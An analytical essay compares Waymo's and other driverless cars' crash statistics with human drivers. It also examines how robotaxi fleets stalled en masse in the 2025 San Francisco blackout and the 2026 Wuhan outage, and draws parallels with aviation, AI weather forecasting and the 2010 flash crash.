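An empty car has no occupants to injure, and nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares driverless crashes across all companies with a national sample of human-driven ones. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the first figure to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments have fallen as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the suggestion that empty cars explain most of the improvement.

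Robotaxis also add traffic by driving empty. About half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, according to *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026). If a robotaxi drives two miles to replace one mile in a private car, an 82% reduction in crashes per mile becomes a 64% reduction per trip. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased overall, but that depends on what the robotaxi replaces. At Waymo's rates, removing one human-driven mile offsets the crashes from about 5.6 driverless miles, but a ride that replaces a train journey removes no human driving and so offsets none.

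Critics also question how independent the evidence is. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that Waymo controls what it releases. Waymo pointed to the crash and location data it publishes, which let outsiders repeat its calculations. The later IIHS study partly meets Liu's objection, but it still relies on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that the companies write. Those reports can be misleading. When Jang used a language model to classify which car had struck the other from the narratives alone, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which, according to the contact data, the driverless car had struck the other. Teoh and colleagues also used the narratives to judge this. Their three human readers may be harder to mislead, but the 91% figure could still be too favourable.

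The comparison is also with average drivers, including careless ones and those in older cars. Waymo cites insurance research covering 25 million miles in which its bodily injury claims were 90% below those for recent car models, so newer vehicles alone don't explain the gap. No comparable figure exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that safety claims mean little without details of the work that remote staff do. Waymo replied that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, had found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice. That finding concerns the quality of the assistance, not how much of it the cars need. The crash record covers cars and remote staff working together, so it can't show how safe the cars would be if staff were too busy to answer.

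Even allowing for these objections, the reduction in ordinary injury crashes looks real and large. It applies to one company on city streets, mostly at low speeds and without snow. Other companies don't publish the mileage needed for the same calculation. IIHS president David Harkey accepts the safety result in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), but warns that federal data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

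### What made flying safer

In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that passengers' risk of death on commercial flights worldwide fell from one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. That is about a 39-fold improvement, over decades in which computers took over much of the flying.

Automation is part of the reason flying became safer. For example, ground proximity warning systems sound an alarm when an aircraft is about to fly into terrain, and such crashes became much rarer among US airlines after regulators required the systems in the 1970s. But over the same half-century, engines became more reliable, radar and weather forecasts improved, and airlines moved emergency training into simulators. Crews learned to challenge a captain's mistakes, and confidential reporting let airlines learn from near misses.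 The risk roughly halved each decade, both before and after computerised cockpits became common in the 1980s. Newer aircraft also tend to fly for airlines with better maintenance and training, so comparing them with older models doesn't isolate the effect of their computers.

Pilots also prevent accidents that would otherwise appear in the statistics. A working group that advised the US Federal Aviation Administration concluded in 2013 that pilots frequently deal with malfunctions and other risks, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. Airliners still carry two pilots, so the record is good evidence for combining automation with trained people but weak evidence for removing those people.

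### AI forecasts in daily use

In weather forecasting, the old and new methods run on the same days, so differences in traffic, training or equipment don't distort the comparison. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put a learned model, the AIFS, into regular operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. It still runs its physics-based system alongside the AIFS. The centre reported that the AIFS beat leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. The AIFS also uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast.

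Google DeepMind's cyclone model had its first public season in 2025. In preliminary figures for the Atlantic, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by about 165 nautical miles on average, compared with about 360 for the GFS, the main US physics-based model. The GFS had a poor year, so the gap probably overstates the DeepMind model's general advantage. The US National Hurricane Center normally publishes its full assessment of a season the following year, so official scores for the 2026 season, which ended on 30 November, are not yet due.

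The Atlantic had only 13 named storms in 2025. Forecasters issue predictions for each storm every few hours, which produces hundreds of scores, but if a model has the winds steering one hurricane wrong, dozens of consecutive forecasts will be wrong for the same reason. The number of storms is therefore a better measure of how much forecasters could learn from the season than the number of forecasts. Routine scores are also little help in predicting how a model will perform on storms outside the range of its training data.

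Low running costs could make a weather service more resilient even if its forecasts are no more accurate. A service that can produce a forecast on modest hardware can afford a backup system in another building. The backup would help if the main computer failed, but not if both systems stopped receiving the observations they need.

### Trading on ordinary days

In a financial market, the service is liquidity, the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much. One common measure is the spread, the difference between the highest price a buyer will pay and the lowest price a seller will accept. If those prices are $20.00 and $20.04, a person who buys a share and immediately sells it loses four cents.

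Algorithmic trading may narrow spreads, but it may also be more common in stocks whose spreads are already narrow. To separate these possibilities, *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used a change at the New York Stock Exchange, where clerks entered the best prices by hand until 2003. Between January and May of that year, the exchange automated the updates for different groups of stocks on different dates. Algorithms gained an advantage by reacting to the faster updates, but only in stocks that had already switched. Comparing those stocks with the others removed the effect of market-wide changes.

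As algorithmic trading increased, spreads narrowed for large stocks, with no clear effect for small stocks. Spreads narrowed mostly because algorithms reduce the risk of trading at outdated prices. A dealer who offers to sell at $20.04 loses money if good news arrives and a faster trader buys before the dealer can change the price. Human dealers set a wider spread to protect themselves from this risk. An algorithm can withdraw or change its offer sooner, so it can set a narrower spread.

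The same speed lets an algorithm stop trading when conditions become dangerous. Hendershott and colleagues studied a period of generally rising prices and left open whether the benefit would last in a turbulent or falling market. They suggested that firms might then switch off their machines, much as some human dealers stopped providing liquidity in the crash of 1987 by not answering their telephones.

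Later work supports part of that concern. Brogaard and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, examined the ten-second intervals with the largest price moves. When one stock moved sharply, high-frequency traders (firms whose algorithms trade very rapidly) on average helped steady it by trading against the move. When several stocks moved sharply together, these firms took more liquidity than they supplied. Anand and Venkataraman (2016) found that market makers on the Toronto exchange tended to cut back together in unfavourable conditions. The supply of willing traders absorbed separate shocks better than shared ones, which is the pattern a high β in the beta-factor model would produce.

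An average spread can hide a collapse of this kind. Suppose a stock's spread is one cent all year except for 20 minutes, when it jumps to a dollar. A US trading year has about 98,000 minutes, so the episode raises the yearly average by only 2%. If algorithms had narrowed the normal spread by 10%, the annual figures would still show an improvement, even though anyone who had to sell during those 20 minutes faced a spread 100 times the usual one.

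### What a record without failures can prove

A simple calculation gives the most that a clean record can prove. Suppose that each trial has the same chance p of failure and that trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still reasonably compatible with such a record is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

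Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

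Waymo has now driven almost that far, but Zipper reports two fatal crashes in roughly its first 127 million miles, neither of which Waymo directly caused. Those two deaths raise the 3 in the formula to 6.3 and the necessary distance to about 580 million miles, even if no one else dies. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divided Waymo's miles by deaths and found that it covers fewer miles per death than American drivers, who average about 80 million.

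That comparison is weak. Two crashes are too few for a reliable rate, and the calculation compares the number of fatal crashes involving a Waymo with a national count of deaths, which includes each death once however many vehicles were involved. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human-driven vehicles were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles, slightly more than Waymo's two. A vehicle can also be involved in a fatal crash without being responsible for it. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) describes a crash in Dallas in which another car hit the man first. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to judge fatal crashes separately. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University estimates that a clear comparison would need about 2 billion miles.

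### Why a million miles can be one test

The rule of three works for separate trials under similar conditions. Ordinary crashes fit this fairly well, because a cyclist running a red light in Phoenix has little to do with a truck changing lanes in Atlanta. For a citywide blackout, the relevant number of trials is the number of blackouts, because miles driven with working traffic lights and phone networks don't test what happens when both fail.

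| Blackouts handled without a mass stop | 95% upper bound on the chance of one next time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |

These figures use the exact formula because 3/n is a poor approximation when n is small. Even ten blackouts without a failure, which could take decades to record in one city, would not rule out a failure rate of one in four.

Adding cars to the same blackout helps little. If m cars face one event and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the amount of independent evidence is about

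$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, 1,000 cars are equivalent to 1.1 independent cars, and with a correlation of 0.1, to about 10. Cars that run the same software and wait for the same remote staff could easily have a correlation near 0.9.

Software updates weaken the record further, because they can change p. In June 2026, nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis were recalled after some had driven past closed ramps into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replies that splitting its miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, that most of its miles are recent anyway, and that it tests every release before using it. A full reset seems too strict, since a new version usually keeps most of what worked in the old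 one. But pooling all the miles assumes that no update made the cars worse. Publishing results by version as well as in total would let readers see whether an update had made the cars worse.

Crash rates omit harm that occurs without a collision. Waymo includes collisions in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance for six minutes and nobody hits it, the number of crashes stays the same. The patient's worse outcome would appear in hospital records, if anywhere, and probably without any mention of the car. Measuring this harm requires other records, such as how long stopped vehicles blocked a lane, how many emergency vehicles they delayed and how many stopped at once. Waymo's 55 avoided serious crashes are a large benefit, but nobody can weigh them against those delays until cities and operators count both.

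## Driverless taxis that stopped together

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis began to stop at them. Most could still drive, but many were waiting for a person to respond to a query.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first contacts remote assistance, staff who answer its questions from a distance, to confirm that it can go. It waits until somebody answers, which usually takes little time. A short delay is worthwhile to keep one car at one dark signal from driving into cross traffic, but on 20 December hundreds of cars were in an area full of dark signals.

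### The afternoon of the blackout

The best record of the day is Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi rides in the state.

| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | First traffic lights go dark; Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for help rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
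| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and hurries to park or recall its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

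The 1,593 figure counts stops, and one car can stop several times. The average was about two stops per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is impossible if only 829 were there.

The count is also a poor measure of the harm to traffic. Waymo points out that it includes waits at congested merges and behind other stationary vehicles, and that some of the cars might have moved without help. It leaves out how long each stop lasted, which matters more. The cars would have stood still for 53 hours in total if every stop had lasted exactly two minutes, and for 266 hours if the average had been ten. A car stopped at the kerb also counts the same as one stopped in the middle of an intersection.

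Waymo had to retrieve the remaining cars by hand. SFCTA's account of a city hearing on 2 March 2026 lists at least 63 retrievals, and first responders moved at least two of the cars themselves. At least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. City staff also struggled to reach the company, and in one case waited almost an hour.

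One of those two fires was the substation fire that had caused the blackout, so a car stopped by the blackout hindered the people dealing with it. This is a small example of the loop in Buldyrev and colleagues' model of interdependent networks, although there is no evidence that the car prolonged the blackout.

Waymo's filing doesn't explain why dark traffic signals caused little trouble for five hours and then a great deal. The sun set just before 5 pm, and the software's confidence may have been lower at night. But the change need not have had a sudden cause, because a fairly modest increase in demand can overwhelm a help desk that had been coping comfortably.

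### Why half a fleet can end up waiting

Suppose a company has N cars and c assistants. Each car requests help λ times per hour of driving and stays put until an assistant answers. Each assistant can answer μ requests an hour. In an invented example with 800 cars and 40 assistants, each request takes one minute to answer, so μ is 60 and the assistants can answer at most cμ = 40 × 60 = 2,400 requests an hour.

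On an ordinary day, each car sends two help requests an hour. The total is about 1,600 requests an hour, which keeps the assistants busy two-thirds of the time. About 26 cars are stopped at any moment, and assistants are already responding to nearly all of them.

Now suppose a blackout raises λ to 6. If all 800 cars kept driving, they would make 4,800 requests an hour, twice what the staff can handle. Cars therefore stop faster than assistants can release them, and the number still driving, D, falls. It stops falling when the driving cars ask questions only as fast as the staff can answer:

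$$\lambda D = c\mu \quad\Rightarrow\quad D = \frac{2400}{6} = 400$$

The other 400 cars are stationary. Forty are getting an answer and 360 are waiting for one. The staff release 40 cars a minute, so a car at the back of the queue waits 9 minutes (360 ÷ 40).

| Requests per car per hour of driving | Cars driving | Cars stopped | Wait for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 774 | 26 | Almost none |
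| 4 | 600 | 200 | 4 minutes |
| 6 | 400 | 400 | 9 minutes |
| 12 | 200 | 600 | 14 minutes |

The staff reach their limit at just over three requests per car per hour. Managers would see a busy but healthy service until requests passed that rate, when the queue would start to build quickly. If requests jump from 2 to 6 per car per hour, about 260 cars are stationary after ten minutes and about 380 after half an hour. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend rides after its requests surged, and the queue in this example would have reached its full length well before then.

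The example also shows how a company could handle dozens of small outages well and learn almost nothing about how large an outage it can handle. Waymo wrote that its practice of asking for confirmation had worked in smaller outages. If a local power cut makes 100 of the 800 cars ask six questions an hour while the rest carry on as usual, the assistants are busy about 80% of the time and there is hardly any wait. The queue starts to grow only when the power cut affects about 240 cars.

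Real queues can be worse than this. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. If the car at the front of a row is last in the queue for help, the four cars behind it stay stuck even after their requests are answered. Smith has also seen poor systems across the industry for sorting and assigning requests, and warns that they can cause spiralling delays beyond those a staff shortage would explain. Harder questions also take longer to answer. If each answer took two minutes instead of one, only 200 of the 800 cars would still be driving at six requests an hour.

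Cars that need a person to come to them join a second, much slower queue. If ten crews each needed 40 minutes per car, they would take over four hours to retrieve 63 cars.

A taxi with a driver never has this problem, because every car has its own decision-maker. That is wasteful on most days, when software could make all the driver's decisions. Much of the saving comes from sharing 40 people among 800 cars, but those people can help only a limited number of cars at once, and a single event can exceed that limit.

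### Waymo's repairs

Three days after the blackout, Waymo wrote in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its operations, out of caution, and would now adapt them to a larger fleet. By the end of January, it had added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dead traffic lights rise suddenly, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the city hearing that cars with this information don't need to contact remote assistance at dark lights at all, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

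The regional marker lowers λ, the rate of requests per car, which is the cheapest remedy. In the invented example, cutting requests from six an hour per car to three would help about as much as doubling the staff to 80. The alert lets managers reduce N, the number of cars, before the queue grows too long. Forty assistants can support about 440 cars at six requests an hour each, so recalling a little under half the fleet would also have been enough.

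Lowering λ will mean fewer blocked streets, but the cars may also make a few mistakes that an assistant would have caught. The confirmations existed because Waymo once thought that a person should sometimes check before a car entered a dark intersection. The company may well have enough experience to drop the check safely, but it has not published figures on how often assistants told a car to wait. The repair also depends on somebody recognising the event as a blackout and on the cars receiving the message.

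Better training could raise μ. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) gives companies guidance on training and assessing remote assistants. But even a 20% gain in speed would not have covered demand at twice the staff's capacity.

Outsiders can't calculate how close Waymo was to its limit. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that at a regulatory conference on 9 January, the company's representative cited trade secrets and declined to give a timeline or the number of stalled cars. Three weeks later Waymo published a timeline and the number of stops, but not how many cars had stalled. At the March hearing it apologised for the disruption but declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, the ratio of remote staff to cars, or when it would add capacity. The first figure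 would show the harm done, and the other two would help outsiders judge whether it could happen again. A rough average was already public. Waymo had told Senator Ed Markey in a February letter that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for about 3,000 cars. That is about one for every 43 cars, less than half the staffing in the invented example, but it doesn't show how many were working on 20 December.

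In its January filing, Waymo also opposed any required response time for customer support, the staff who talk to passengers. It argued that staffing needs will change as fleets grow and cars need less help. That is probably true on an average day, but the average number of questions per car could fall every year while the number in a citywide emergency stayed high. A company that staffed for the average would then have fewer people available in an emergency.

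### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had over 1,000 cars in Wuhan when many of them stopped on a Tuesday evening. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the first cars stalled at 8:57 pm.

The police confirmed only that numerous cars had stopped in the road and could not move, that the passengers got out safely, and that nobody was injured. Their preliminary explanation was a "system failure", and the investigation was still open. The figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a news video, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

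iFeng's news report *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) puts the number of stopped cars at 80 to 100 and describes several rear-end collisions. It attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which made the cars stop where they were. A passenger's account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) fits this explanation. A message on the car's screen said staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten, and a customer service agent then mentioned a network fault. Another passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

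The lost link is plausible but unproven, since it rests on an agent's remark on a chaotic evening and Baidu had still not published a cause by September. The figure of 100 stopped cars also seems low, because a complete loss of the cloud service should have stopped every Apollo Go car on the road. Either only a small part of the fleet was driving, the fault reached only some of the cars, or many more than 100 stopped.

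If the press accounts are right, the Wuhan failure was different from the one in San Francisco. San Francisco had too few assistants to answer the cars' questions, so more assistants or fewer questions could have solved the problem. In Wuhan, the cars lost contact with all the assistants, so adding more would not have helped. This was a clear common-cause failure, in which one broken connection stopped cars that had nothing wrong with them.

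Recovery times differed even more. Waymo's San Francisco service was back within a day, while Apollo Go stayed off Wuhan's roads for about four months and then returned only to some outlying districts. China also suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Measured as lost service over time, Wuhan's loss was more than a hundred times San Francisco's, and nearly all of it came from the decision to keep the cars parked. Whether that decision was too cautious depends on the cause of the stoppage, which Baidu has not disclosed. Passengers still had ordinary taxis, so the long suspension probably did less harm than the measure suggests. It would do much more harm in a city where robotaxis had replaced ordinary taxis.

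### When stopping is not safe enough

The minimal risk condition is the state, usually a stop, that a driverless vehicle enters when it cannot continue safely. Stopping a faulty car keeps it from hitting something at speed. But a stationary car in a fast lane can cause a crash, and a hundred stationary cars can close a road. Stops that minimize the risk for each car considered alone may therefore create a large risk for the city.

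Smith has argued for years that the international definitions of driving automation need a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Under those definitions, a level 3 car needs a person ready to take over, and a level 4 car must reach safety without one. In Smith's view, a car that waits for remote help in an active lane, where a human driver would not wait, is arguably a level 3 car labelled level 4. Companies can reply that the car is in no immediate danger and that somebody will answer shortly. That is a fair defence on an ordinary day but not during a mass stoppage.

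China has begun to set such a floor. Its industry ministry published the first draft of the rules in February 2026, before the Wuhan stoppage. The draft requires a level 3 car to carry out a "minimal risk strategy" if its driver ignores a request to take over, which can include moving to a place where it doesn't hinder traffic, according to Caixin Global's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

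The ministry opened a later draft for a week of comments in June. According to iFeng, the draft requires a car to respond reasonably using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and prohibits leaving the problem to remote staff. Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) lists specific requirements for level 4 cars among the revisions.

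China issued the final standard on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires cars to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, and it regulates when and how they carry out the minimal risk strategy, according to Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). It also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode.

Such a rule targets the right weakness because each car would have to handle a failure on its own. Its effect depends on what counts as a reasonable response. A car allowed to stop in its lane could comply and still block an ambulance. Requiring the car to leave the lane may not work on an elevated road with no shoulder, and a car that keeps moving when it can't reliably detect its surroundings can hurt somebody. Inspectors could test the rule by disconnecting a whole group of cars in traffic and recording where each one ends up.

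Some Chinese cities regulate the number of staff instead. According to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles require one remote safety officer per car, or one per three cars with approval, and the operator must send staff to an immobilised car within 15 minutes. Jiangmen, a smaller city, requires one officer per three cars. In the invented example, one assistant per three cars would mean 267 people for 800 cars. If they all answered requests, the queue would start to grow only when each car sent about 30 requests per hour of driving. That is a very large margin, but it would require nearly seven times as many staff and would not help if cars lost their connection.

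### Fireworks and floods

After a failure, an operator can fix the specific trigger or the wider weakness it exposed. Two later events in San Francisco give some idea of which Waymo fixed.

On the evening of 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo taxis got stuck in traffic as crowds left a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of battery while waiting, and crews had to tow them. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026) mentions a resident who sat in traffic for two hours.

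The December repairs addressed dark traffic lights, so they were little help with this different problem. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, told ABC7 News that a car without communications can't get help, and that Waymo has only "a few dozen" remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. Waymo said in February that it had about 70, covering all of its cities.

Blame for the traffic itself is harder to assign. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state that immobilised robotaxis had blocked key streets and brought traffic to a standstill. He wanted companies to prove that their cars can cope with such events before deploying them. Uber also blamed Waymo, although it has a commercial interest in doing so. But the bridge was closed and a very large crowd was leaving at once, which would have caused long delays even without robotaxis. *Waymo Under Fire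 For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had successfully supported World Cup games, the Super Bowl and other big events. A fair count would include those events, though newspapers rarely cover nights when the taxis work. Still, organisers announce fireworks displays in advance, and a company that had learned the general lesson of December could have kept most of its cars away from this one.

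On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car had blocked a flooded intersection and another had broken down elsewhere. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis caused traffic jams. This was far fewer than in December or July. The company had recent experience with floods, because a fault had sent some of its cars into deep water in San Antonio that spring.

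Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service from 4 am on 23 November, ahead of storms and unusually high tides, while city officials were asking people to avoid unnecessary travel. KJLH's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) quotes the mayor's thanks.

Waymo therefore seems to have learned to withdraw earlier. In December it suspended rides almost six hours after the first lights went dark. On 18 November it cut the fleet in advance but paused only once the streets had flooded, and on 23 November it stopped before the storm. Withdrawing earlier is better for ambulances and other drivers, but it is much weaker evidence that the cars have become better at handling such conditions, since parked cars don't show how they would have driven.

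Withdrawing a fleet before every storm is a safe way to fail, but it still counts as lost service. For now, passengers can call a driver or take a bus instead. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency plans that account for mass dependence on automated vehicles, lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. If many households had given up their cars and most taxi drivers had left the trade, pausing service before an evacuation could do more harm than a few blocked intersections.

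Withdrawing the cars works only when there is a forecast. Koopman, who called the December stoppage an "operational management failure", asked in Fortune's report what would have happened in an earthquake. An earthquake could strike while thousands of cars were on the road. The lights and phone networks might fail together, and the depots might lose power, as Waymo's facilities did in December. The alert and the regional marker would help only if somebody could still reach the cars.

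### Human drivers in the same blackout

Other traffic in the city was also disrupted on 20 December, although many accounts compare Waymo's cars with traffic that was otherwise flowing. In a blog post, Waymo blamed most of the gridlock on the outage and the large number of dead signals. Police officers had to direct traffic by hand, and the city advised residents to stay at home.

Human drivers had one clear advantage in not having to wait for permission to cross. Fortune describes an Uber driver who swerved through five Waymos crowding an intersection to reach a passenger. A driver, Joseph Augusto, testified that a stalled Waymo had trapped him in heavy rain, with nobody in the car to talk to. These stories make it believable that people coped better at dark intersections, but both witnesses noticed the robotaxis because they were in the way, and there was no public hearing for people stuck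 behind confused human drivers.

People also make mistakes at dark signals that a cautious robotaxi would not. Some drive straight through without noticing the signal, and others follow the car in front too closely and block the intersection. If human drivers kept moving but crashed more often, the comparison would have to weigh delays against injuries. Waymo's lower crash rate on ordinary days isn't enough to make that comparison.

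Better evidence could come from records that probably already exist:

- Waymo's cameras filmed the vehicles around its cars. Analysts could measure how long human drivers and robotaxis each took to cross the same dark intersection.
- Location data from buses and ride-hailing drivers would show how speeds changed on each street, hour by hour.
- Ambulance and fire dispatch logs would show which journeys were late, and the crews could say what had blocked them.
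- Police and insurance records would give the number of crashes at dark signals.

The fairest comparison would be between streets that lost their signals at the same time and had similar traffic but different numbers of robotaxis. If delays were about the same before 5 pm and then grew much more on the streets with many Waymos, the help queue would be the likely cause. Researchers would have to adjust for robotaxis gathering where passengers are, which is where traffic is worst anyway. A blackout from before the city had robotaxis would provide a second baseline.

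Human-driven cars could have caused more obstruction in total even if each robotaxi caused more on average. In an invented example, 829 robotaxis block lanes for a total of 300 hours and 50,000 human-driven cars for 3,000 hours. Human drivers would then have caused ten times as much obstruction, which would support Waymo's account of the gridlock. But each robotaxi would have caused about six times as much as each human-driven car on average, and the robotaxis' total would grow with the fleet. The city needs the totals to explain that night's gridlock and the rates to decide how many robotaxis it can safely have in the next blackout.

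Waymo already sends the commission stoppage data in confidential quarterly reports. When the company released the December figures, it said it was not giving up its claim to keep the rest private. Researchers could begin the comparison with the start time, end time and lane position of each stop, without seeing the company's software.

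## Automated trading that went wrong

Financial markets automated long before taxis did, and they record every trade, so investigators can reconstruct a failure almost second by second. The software in the two best-documented cases followed fixed rules and did not use learned models or AI agents, but the cases are still useful for judging AI because they show what happens when software acts faster than people can check it.

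### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together. Their findings, in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), start with the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

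Investors who own shares can sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall. On 6 May, with prices already volatile and buyers scarce, a mutual fund group set out to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the group used some manual trading and algorithms that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

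| Eastern time | Events |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts as the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level; the exchange pauses trading |
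| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before to see who had absorbed the selling. They classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and a larger group of slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Long-term investors wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy.

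The high-frequency traders' share of trading fell from 34% to 29%, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded at least two-thirds more contracts than usual. But they were no more willing to hold contracts, so the market's capacity to absorb a large sale had not grown with the volume.

The 9% rule took volume as a sign that buyers were available. An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose other trading amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and fast traders resell each contract from the algorithm m times before it reaches somebody who keeps it. If V is total volume per minute, it settles at:

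$$V = 10{,}000 + (1+m) \times 0.09V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{10{,}000}{1 - 0.09(1+m)}$$

| Resales per contract | Total volume per minute | Algorithm's sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,989 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 21,739 | 1,957 | 38 minutes |
| 8 | 52,632 | 4,737 | 16 minutes |

The algorithm sells almost five times as fast in the last row as in the first, although the number of lasting buyers has not increased. If each contract is resold just over ten times, the formula has no solution, because every sale creates enough volume to trigger another at least as large. A human broker given the same 9% instruction would probably have asked why volume was rising while the price collapsed.

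### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), which runs the E-mini market, disputed the emphasis on this one order. The order made up 1.3% of the day's volume and under 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. More than half of it went through while the price was rising, which fits the regulators' figures, since the algorithm still had about 40,000 contracts to sell at 2:45. If the order had been enough to cause a crash, the larger part, sold during the recovery, should have stopped the price from rising.

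But an order can use up the market's capacity to absorb sales before the steepest part of the fall. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold more than six times as many contracts as the high-frequency traders and market makers were ever willing to hold. CME Group also had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly.

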